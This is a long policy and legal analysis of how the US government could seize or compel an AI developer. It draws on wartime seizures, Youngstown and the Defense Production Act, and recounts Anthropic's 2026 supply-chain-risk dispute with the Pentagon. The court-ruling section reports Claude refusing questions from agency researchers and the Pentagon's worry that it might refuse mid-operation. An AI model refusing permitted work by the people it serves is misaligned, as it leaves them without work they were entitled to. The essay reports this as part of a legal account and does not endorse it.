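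The handover of Hanford is a poor guide to how a takeover of an AI company would go. General Electric could take over a working plant with a fairly settled process. AI methods are still changing, so a new operator would need the researchers as well as the model.

Atomic energy also had no private customers in 1942. The state was the only buyer of plutonium, so its monopoly did not interrupt anyone's service or reduce any company's sales. AI developers sell to businesses and individuals in many countries. A government that took over a developer would have to keep serving its customers or explain why it had stopped, and the telephone takeover of 1918 showed how quickly customers blame the government for a worse deal. A takeover would also put at risk the sales revenue that helps pay for research.

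The same market could weaken a company's ability to refuse. DuPont could turn down the secretary of war because it had a large chemical business to return to. Google is in a similar position today. OpenAI and Anthropic would have little left if they gave up AI, so a threat to their contracts or their supply of computers would hurt them more than any threat Groves could have made to DuPont.

### Materials and copies

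The raw material for a bomb was extremely scarce. Only about one part in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction most readily, and separating it required enormous plants. A state could therefore control who built a bomb by controlling the ore and the plants. Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent. Few companies can make them, and the data centers that use them are large and consume a great deal of electricity. A 1946 rule required a license each time uranium changed hands. A government could fairly easily apply the same rule to chips, which would give it a way to control AI companies without owning them.

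Control over advanced chips would be weaker than control over uranium was, because companies around the world already own such chips and use them for ordinary work. In 1946, hardly any enriched uranium was in private hands.

An AI model is also much easier to copy than a bomb. A thief who stole the plans for Hanford would still have needed years and a fortune to build another plant, and each bomb needed its own plutonium or uranium. Stolen model weights are already the finished product. Even with huge plants and severe secrecy laws, the United States was the only nuclear power for just four years before the Soviet test of 1949.

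Copying makes a takeover easier for a state that wants to use a model, since the state can demand the weights and leave the company's buildings and staff alone. It makes exclusive control harder, because officials would have to find every copy even if Congress declared all frontier model weights government property, as it did with plutonium. The 1946 patent rules would also work poorly for AI, because companies protect their most valuable methods mainly by keeping them secret. The duty to report discoveries would be more useful to a government than the power to revoke patents.

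### Private money

The government financed the Manhattan Project and bore the risk of failure, so it had no large group of investors to buy out afterwards. A government that took over Anthropic would have to compensate its shareholders and deal with its computing commitments, which alone are more than ten times the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Under the 1946 formula, the government would immediately pay half of its own estimate of the compensation due, which for a leading AI company could still be an enormous sum.

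That cost makes a takeover harder while the companies are doing well. If one of them could not meet its commitments, the government could attach conditions to a rescue without seizing anything.

Congress would find the 1954 Act easier to adapt to AI than the 1946 monopoly, because so much of the property is already private. It might license the largest training runs, leave the data centers in private hands, and define the emergencies in which the government could operate them. AI companies would probably resist licensing more than the reactor builders did, because a 1954 license let a company do something that had been illegal, while an AI developer would need one to continue what it already does freely.

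## The 1952 steel seizure and the legal limits on a takeover today

In 1952, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without a law that allowed it. The Supreme Court made him give them back in less than two months. Its decision, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, would be the first obstacle for a president who tried to seize an AI developer by executive order.

### Truman and the steel mills

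In late 1951, while American troops were fighting in Korea, the steel companies and the United Steelworkers union failed to agree on a new contract. Truman sent the dispute to a federal wage board, and the union postponed its strike while the board worked. In March 1952 the board recommended a raise. The companies refused to pay it unless they could charge more for steel than the government's price controls allowed. On April 4 the union called a nationwide strike for April 9.

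A few hours before the strike was to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his secretary of commerce, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. He said a stoppage would endanger the soldiers in Korea, because nearly all weapons needed steel. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay in their jobs and run the mills for the government, much as Burleson had told the telephone managers in 1918. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court.

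Truman reported to Congress the next morning and again on April 21, but Congress neither approved the seizure nor stopped it. On April 30 a federal judge, David Pine, ordered the government to give up the mills. An appeals court suspended his order the same day. The Supreme Court heard arguments on May 12 and ruled against Truman on June 2, by six votes to three. The steelworkers then walked out for 53 days.

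Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a president needs authority from a statute or from the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Being commander in chief did not entitle him to take private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production. Two statutes, including the original Defense Production Act (DPA), allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It considered the DPA's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the emergency. A president who wanted to take control of a new AI model quickly might well find any procedure set by Congress too slow as well.

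Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented. He argued that Congress had paid for the fighting in Korea and created the price controls, so the president had a duty to keep both going until Congress decided what to do about the strike. He also pointed to earlier presidents who had seized property in emergencies.

### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson agreed that Truman should lose, and he said a president's power depends on what Congress has done. A president is strongest when Congress has authorized his action, expressly or by implication, because he then has Congress's powers as well as his own. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. He is weakest when he acts against the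 will of Congress, and he can then win only if the Constitution gives him sole control of the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had considered seizures and chosen other methods. In 1947 it rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants to stop strikes, and instead let them ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman didn't use this procedure, partly because the union had already voluntarily delayed its strike for longer than that. Congress had also written detailed conditions into the two seizure laws, and Truman had bypassed them.

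The seizure of an AI developer is harder to place in Jackson's categories. Congress has passed no law on taking over AI companies, and the bills that mention "potential nationalization" would only have officials study it. A president could therefore claim to be in the zone of twilight. The company could reply that Congress gave presidents a general power to requisition property in 1950, let it expire in 1953 and has never restored it. The company's argument seems stronger, since Jackson also inferred what Congress wanted from the powers it had withheld.

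But its position could weaken over time. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld presidential orders that suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran. No statute clearly authorized this, but Congress had long accepted similar settlements. If presidents keep issuing orders about AI models and Congress keeps tolerating them, government lawyers will be able to cite that history in a later case.

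### Wartime seizures with Congress's approval

Franklin Roosevelt began seizing plants to stop strikes before Congress had given him a general power to do so. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, he sent troops to a North American Aviation factory in California where a strike had halted production of military aircraft. Jackson, then attorney general, defended the seizure.

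Truman's lawyers reminded Justice Jackson in 1952 that he, as the government's advocate, had defended the seizure of North American Aviation. Jackson replied that his old arguments did not bind him as a judge. He added that the cases differed because North American Aviation had direct contracts to supply the government, and nobody had claimed that the steel companies did. A frontier AI developer with large Pentagon contracts would be more like North American Aviation. Ties with the military might therefore give the government a somewhat better legal argument for a seizure, though a remark in one justice's opinion would not settle the case.

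Congress gave the president clearer authority to seize businesses in June 1943, when it passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The president could take over a plant, mine or other facility that made things useful to the war if a labor dispute threatened its output. He had to return it within 60 days of restoring normal production. A company could still dispute whether its business qualified under the law, but it could not argue that the president had no authority at all, as the steel companies did in 1952.

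The retailer Montgomery Ward disputed that the law covered it. It had refused to follow the orders of the wartime labor board, and in April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his Chicago office. The government took over more of the company's stores and warehouses that December. A district judge ruled that the law did not cover a retailer, but an appeals court disagreed in June 1945. The war ended before the Supreme Court could decide, after the government had run the seized properties for most of a year.

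One seizure law of this kind, section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, remains in force. It lets the president order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, and take over the plant of a company that refuses to supply them at a fair price. This was the other law that Truman bypassed. Its wording suits ammunition better than software. A general model that millions of civilians use is hard to describe as exclusively for the armed forces, though a version built for the Pentagon would fit more easily.

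### What the Defense Production Act can compel

When Congress passed the DPA in 1950, it gave the president power to requisition equipment, materials and facilities for national defense, with compensation. Congress let that power expire in 1953. The president can still use the Act to direct some of a company's business, but not to take ownership of the company.

In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the milder power to have government orders filled first from the power to impose a contract. Agencies routinely use these priority orders, including for software and computer services. An AI developer that received one would have to serve the government before its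 other customers, but with the same product. A large enough order could still hurt a company short of computing power by displacing its commercial customers.

The Act also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he considers necessary. Truman's government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War, and Trump and Biden redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since Korea. The plan in AI 2027 to give one developer its competitors' data centers would stretch that power considerably. Advanced chips might well meet the additional conditions for controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president must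 find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs would otherwise disrupt that market.

Lawyers disagree about whether the government can order a product that a company doesn't make. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe it can. Baker thinks Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The Commerce Department's regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise. The administration could therefore withdraw this protection from a company that was resisting it.

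A demand to drop terms of use is harder to classify. Suppose a developer sells a model on condition that customers don't use it for mass surveillance. The government can argue that removing the condition doesn't change the product, since the weights are identical. The developer can argue that its conditions are part of the service and that it sells nobody an unrestricted version. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the broad wording of the allocation power favors the government. A developer that had already relaxed its terms for one agency would have more trouble claiming that no unrestricted version existed.

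The government would have a weaker case if it ordered a company to retrain a model to stop refusing certain requests, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could answer that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order. But the FBI relied on an old law that only helps courts carry out their other powers, while the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies.

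Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question. A developer could argue that training a model is a form of editing, and that the government was making the company express values it rejects. The Supreme Court recognized in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some choices built into algorithms are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this goes. Officials might also be unable to specify what they were ordering because, as jhallard points out, nobody fully understands how a model's abilities relate to its refusals.

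A company that willfully disobeys an order under this part of the Act faces a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible face up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a leading AI developer, but its executives would want to avoid prison. Rozenshtein therefore expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for immediate relief.

### Reports under the 2023 order, and the Act's expiry date

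Biden's 2023 executive order relied on a much milder part of the DPA, the power to gather information about industry. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report on their training activities, how they protected the weights, and what they found when they attacked their own models to look for weaknesses. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order.

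Republicans had called even this use of the DPA "overreach", but it set a precedent that would make it harder for a company to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI. A president could also restore the reports without a new law, and the incident reports that Clayton's group is considering might be based on the same power.

That is true only while the Act is in force, and its main powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. An August draft, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to December 11. Trump signed the stopgap spending bill on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026), and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities it extended. The powers to issue priority orders, allocate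 goods and demand reports therefore last through December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them again. The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) forecast a year-end package or another short extension of the expiring programs.

The Act's section on voluntary agreements is permanent, so it would survive a lapse. Trump used it in June 2026 to let munitions makers cooperate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. The same section could help willing AI companies pool some of their work, as Aschenbrenner expects them to, but it does not let the president force them to do so.

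Some members of Congress want to narrow the compulsory powers. Representative Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed that a president could control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, and normally for no more than a year. This would restrain the president less than it appears to, because he declares national emergencies himself. It also would not limit ordinary priority orders to a single company. The proposal sets a firmer limit on ownership by barring the government from using the Act to acquire 15 percent or more of any company.

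### Other emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to cut a developer off from foreign customers or investors, which might hurt the company badly. The act is poorly suited to taking over an American company, because it allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of the tariffs Trump had imposed under the act, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that courts distrust sweeping claims based on vague wording.

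The Communications Act of 1934 gives presidents powers similar to Wilson's wartime powers over radio and telephones. When a president proclaims a state or threat of war, he can close or take control of facilities for wire communication, with compensation. It isn't obvious that a data center counts as such a facility, though it depends on many of them.

### Just compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts normally set the amount at market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The owners of an AI company could not demand a higher price merely because the government needed its model urgently. But they could expect to be paid for more than buildings and computers, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, and model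 weights are among an AI company's most valuable trade secrets.

Temporary control can also be expensive. During the Second World War, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for several years, and the owner lost its customers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the government had to pay for the damage to the business as well as rent for the building. Two years later, in a case about a coal mine that Roosevelt had seized in 1943, the Court made the government bear losses of only $2,241.46 from a wage increase the government had ordered. An AI developer whose customers moved to a competitor during a year of government control could claim far more.

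Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on September 29, 2026, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that price, a 51 percent stake would cost

0.51 × $1.4 trillion = $714 billion.

House appropriators proposed $1.07 trillion for defense in fiscal year 2027, according to Defense Daily, and Trump requested $1.5 trillion, according to *House Panel Unveils $1.15T FY27 Defense Policy Bill* (Edwards, 2026). The stake would cost about two-thirds of the House proposal, or 48 percent of Trump's request. It would cost about 80 times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

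The $1.4 trillion is the valuation OpenAI was seeking, and a court might choose a different one. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the same stake would have cost $435 billion, so waiting six months would have added about $280 billion. The stake might not give the government control, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the right to appoint the company's directors when OpenAI restructured in 2025. The government would have to acquire that right too.

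Comparing a one-time purchase with an annual budget also exaggerates the burden somewhat, because the government would own valuable shares afterwards. If it borrowed the $714 billion at an illustrative 4 percent, the interest would be about $29 billion a year. The larger financial risk is that the shares would lose much of their value if researchers left after the takeover.

The government can avoid most of these costs by controlling a company without taking it. Under a priority order, it pays for what it buys. A rule that delays a model's release would probably not count as a taking if the company could still run its business. The duty to pay compensation therefore gives officials a strong reason to prefer contracts and rules, but does little to limit how much control they can gain through them.

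### What a president could do before a court stopped him

A president acting alone can get the government priority access to an existing model while the Defense Production Act remains in force. He can also demand information, restrict foreign dealings and tell agencies to stop buying from a company, as Trump did to Anthropic. He would need Congress to provide a general power to seize AI companies, a mandatory licensing system or the money for a majority stake. He could order a company to remove a model's terms of use or retrain the model, and leave the company to challenge the order.

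Congress might act quickly after a frightening demonstration or an attack, as the House did in 1918 when it voted for the power to take over the telephones. If Congress passed a similar law for AI, *Youngstown* would offer a developer almost no protection, because Jackson's reasoning favors a president who acts with Congress's approval. The company could still demand compensation and raise objections such as free speech, but could no longer argue that the president lacked authority.

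A court can sometimes issue a temporary restraining order within days, but in the steel case Judge Pine ruled 22 days after the seizure, and because of the appeal the government held the mills for 55 days. The delay did little lasting damage because Sawyer could return the mills in working order. AI model weights are different because the government could copy them within hours. A judge could order officials to delete the copy or stop using it, but would have trouble checking compliance on a classified network. A developer would therefore need a restraining order before it handed anything over.

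A company whose model already runs on government computers would be in a worse position. If officials ignored the contract's limits on use, the company could usually recover only money. Another federal law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission and leaves the owner to sue for payment. That law doesn't cover trade secrets, but the company would have to persuade a judge that its case was really about secrets rather than a broken contract.

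Courts also can't help a company that decides not to sue. Baker observes that officials can sometimes get what they want through consultation, because the possibility that they have the legal power to insist gives them enough leverage. The steel companies had little to lose by suing Truman, since most of their customers were private businesses. An AI developer that depends on the Pentagon for revenue and on other agencies for chips and permits has much more to lose, so closer ties with the government may make it less willing to sue.

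## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic was already doing classified military work when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to force the company to comply, then barred it from defense contracts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, won in one and lost in the other. The ban was still in force in early December 2026, although the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using the company's most capable hacking model.

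### Claude in classified work

In November 2024 Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon in offering Claude to American intelligence and defense agencies. In June 2025 it announced Claude Gov, a version for agencies that handle classified information, and a month later the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military may have used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul.

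The Pentagon came to depend heavily on Anthropic. In June 2026 it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026), effectively admitting that it had relied on one.

Rozenshtein writes that Anthropic had ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance since it entered the defense market. The Pentagon presumably knew this when it put Claude on its networks, but it began to object strongly only after the model had become useful.

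### The argument over "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic replied that it supported every lawful national-security use except weapons that operate without human supervision and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and that such surveillance would violate Americans' basic rights.

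The Pentagon held that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. This is a reasonable principle, but the law permits more surveillance than many people expect. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that its analysts had searched commercially purchased location data from Americans' phones, without a warrant, in five investigations over two and a half years. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) recounts the episode along with an argument by Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology. Randall writes that East Germany's secret police kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them, a limit that AI removes. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have met Anthropic's concern.

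The two sides also described the restrictions differently. In a November interview with CNBC, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader categories than fully autonomous weapons. He may have meant the company's general terms of service, while Anthropic meant the exceptions it had requested in the negotiations. If Michael was right about the terms that applied to the military, Anthropic's description of its exceptions as narrow was misleading; otherwise, the Pentagon was exaggerating what it had lost.

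### The threat and the deadline

On Tuesday, February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said he might otherwise use the Defense Production Act. The act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it might not let the government change a company's product or terms of use. According to Freedom Bunker's article on the founders' letter, Anthropic later confirmed the threat in its share-sale prospectus.

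Anthropic did not give in. On Friday, February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that months of negotiations had reached an impasse over the two exceptions. It added that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted the company directly about the status of the talks.

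The two threats rested on nearly opposite premises. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to defense, while the designation treated it as too dangerous to keep. A defender of the Pentagon could answer that a product can be both, since a model that the armed forces depend on does the most harm if it refuses an order at the wrong moment. Still, excluding Anthropic punished the company and warned other suppliers, but it gave the Pentagon none of the access it had demanded and left Anthropic in full control of its models.

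### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth signed the determination on March 3, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic received the letter the next day, and on March 5 a senior defense official said it was "effective immediately", according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

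He relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10, the title of federal law that governs the armed forces, addresses the risk that an adversary might compromise a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) defines the risk more broadly and lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts. The government had normally reserved such designations for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations separately, because FASCSA challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

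| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic | September 25, 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

The designation affected more than the Pentagon's own purchases. For example, a company that used Claude to write software for a fighter jet might have to replace Claude. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the letter applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. A contractor could keep using Claude for its other business.

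Lawyers who advise contractors have been more cautious. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that a contractor has no duty to remove Claude until a Pentagon contracting officer tells it to in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still recommends that defense contractors treat the order as an active requirement and also look for indirect uses of Anthropic's technology. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon asked some contractors to certify that they were not using it. A contractor that could not easily trace every use of Claude in its software would have had a reason to drop it altogether, whatever the order's precise scope.

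### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found its designation as a supply chain risk under section 3252 "illegal and baseless", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The statute is about adversaries, and nobody had shown that Anthropic was one or was acting for one.

Lin also found that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. She concluded that officials acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. The government can generally stop buying a product, but it may not use its purchasing power to punish a supplier for its speech. Her permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the agencies' related enforcement actions.

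### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation four weeks later. It held that FASCSA is broader than section 3252, because it covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. Under this interpretation, the Pentagon did not have to show that Anthropic meant any harm. The court did not say that Lin had misread section 3252.

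The Pentagon originally warned that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology" during military operations. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

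The court also relied on Claude's record inside the government. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that one operation the Pentagon was considering would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon said that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges asked only whether this concern was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because the case involved national security. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals.

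This reasoning could apply to almost any frontier developer, since they all train their models to refuse some requests and most can update them. If training a model to refuse counts as a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could use the same law against another company whose model refused a task. National Law Review similarly warns that the decision could lead agencies to use a law aimed at hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in their way.

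The ruling is easier to defend as a decision about military purchasing, because commanders need to know that their software will work and judges are poorly placed to second-guess them. But the Pentagon could have addressed that concern by not renewing its contract, without telling other companies to remove Claude from their work. The majority accepted the Pentagon's claim that no milder measure was reasonably available.

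FASCSA also required the Pentagon to follow certain procedures before excluding the company, which it did not do, but the court called this a harmless error. On free speech, the majority said that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a particular contract term, and that its public advocacy had nothing to do with the order. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding about motive, since both courts considered the same events and largely the same evidence. The judges formally reviewed different orders, so both rulings can stand for now.

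Judge Henderson dissented. She read FASCSA as requiring the same malicious intent as section 3252, which would have made the second designation unlawful too.

### The position in December 2026

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 18 the government opposed a rehearing, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

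The court had not announced a decision by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has overturned rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a win for Anthropic.

The Pentagon has shown no sign of softening its position. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk and cited the appeals court's decision. His office also makes him a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so one of Anthropic's firmest opponents helps coordinate the administration's advice on overseeing AI companies.

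### The reported use of Mythos by the NSA

The Pentagon was slow to stop using Claude. CNBC reported that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. In mid-June, when Hegseth boasted that his department had expelled Anthropic "forever", the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models. Up to a third presumably still used them, more than three months after the designation. The Pentagon set September 30 as its deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic.

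Yet according to press reports in June, the NSA was using Mythos against Chinese networks. The Cairo Review reported that Anthropic had engineers inside the agency. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was apparently relying on a company that the department's leaders were trying to remove.

On-the-record statements support some of this account. In May, Michael said that Mythos's ability to find and repair software vulnerabilities made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus confirms that governments use the company's products for cybersecurity and "intelligence collection". But that sentence refers to the federal government, state governments and American allies together, and does not name an agency. In November, Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for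 its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

None of these statements mentions the NSA, Chinese networks or engineers at an agency. It is well established that the Pentagon was removing Claude from its military work and that the government treated Mythos as a special case. The NSA's use of Mythos is plausible and consistent with what officials have said, but the evidence for it is still press reports. The evidence that Anthropic's engineers work inside the agency is weaker.

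If the reports are accurate, Anthropic has not obviously contradicted itself, because looking for flaws in a foreign government's networks is neither mass surveillance of Americans nor the use of an autonomous weapon. The government's position is less consistent, since it is unclear how the NSA would reconcile its use of Mythos with an order that excludes Anthropic from Defense Department contracts. A likely explanation is that officials applied the ban only where they had acceptable substitutes.

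### What the prospectus says about government control

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1 and made it public on October 26. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 at an offer price of $83, and the company raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages cover risks.

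The prospectus lists several ways in which the government has already hurt the company or could do so again:

- The designation and Trump's order to agencies may cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters report.
- In June, export restrictions led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, and the company warns that the government could take similar action in the future.
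- The dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the lawsuits end. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes this warning.
- Officials could respond to the company's public positions with investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in procurement, or visa decisions that affect employees. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico, gives this list.

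Press accounts differ on whether the prospectus covers the risk of nationalization. Nolan discusses the Pentagon dispute under the heading "possible nationalization". Two weeks later, Porcaro wrote in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that the prospectus might have omitted the risk of the government seizing control. Both could be right if the prospectus mentions nationalization in general terms but does not explain how the government might acquire the company's controlling shares.

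Companies list many risks partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so a warning doesn't show that Anthropic's executives expect the event it describes. The factual statements are stronger evidence, because Anthropic could face legal liability if it had invented the threat to use the Defense Production Act or misstated its revenue from government work.

Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint. The company had sales of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. One percent of sales would be $46 million for 2025, or about $464 million a year at the pace of that quarter. Yet Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the loss must have come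 from commercial customers, including companies that also work for the Pentagon.

### Two shares that control the company

Porcaro's argument is about an unusual feature of Anthropic's ownership. The government could gain control of a company with a single class of shares by taking 51 percent of them.

Anthropic has separated control from financial value. A trust holds a "Class T" share that lets it appoint a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds a "Class F" share with 50.1 percent of the votes. Neither share has a claim on the profits. If ordinary shares divide the remaining votes equally, a government that acquired 51 percent of them would have only

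0.51 × 49.9 percent ≈ 25 percent

of the votes, even though it might have paid more than $700 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation Porcaro uses. The founders could still outvote it.

A government that took the two special shares instead would control the whole company. Porcaro suggests compensation might be far below $1.4 trillion, because neither share pays its owner anything. He also thinks ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated purpose ahead of shareholders' returns, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the trust may act against shareholders' financial interests.

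Porcaro is probably too optimistic about the discount. Control of one of the world's most valuable companies would have a high market value even without dividends. The government would also need legal authority for the seizure, as Truman did for the steel mills, and researchers could still resign. Porcaro acknowledges most of these problems and does not expect such a seizure soon. But his argument shows that an ownership structure designed to keep investors from controlling Anthropic could leave the state with less to seize.

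### How Anthropic's ties affected the outcome

More than a year of defense work did not protect Anthropic from Hegseth. Officials who relied on Claude may have argued for the company inside the government, but they did not prevent the designation. Amodei's access to the president did not get the ban lifted either. He and the president had dinner in late September, according to Mint, and in November the administration was still fighting the company in court.

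Anthropic's defense ties made it more vulnerable in the dispute. Its refusals mattered because the Pentagon depended on Claude, and the evidence that Claude had refused to help came from its work for the government. The judges also cited the company's objection to a planned operation, which would never have arisen if Anthropic had stayed out of defense. A developer with no defense business could still have angered Trump, but the Pentagon would have had much less evidence to cite in calling it an unreliable supplier.

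The Pentagon's dependence on Claude also gave Anthropic some protection. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude and used it in a war in the meantime. The special treatment of Mythos suggests that a capability with no good substitute can survive a political campaign against its maker. This protection may not last, because the Pentagon has spent 2026 reducing its dependence on any one supplier.

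Competition may have protected Anthropic from compulsion more effectively than its own ties to security agencies did. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic failed, and other developers were also willing to supply AI for classified networks. Hegseth could therefore exclude Anthropic without leaving the military short of AI. If Claude had been the only adequate model, he would have had a much stronger reason to carry out his threat to invoke the Defense Production Act. This is an inference, because no public document explains why he chose exclusion.

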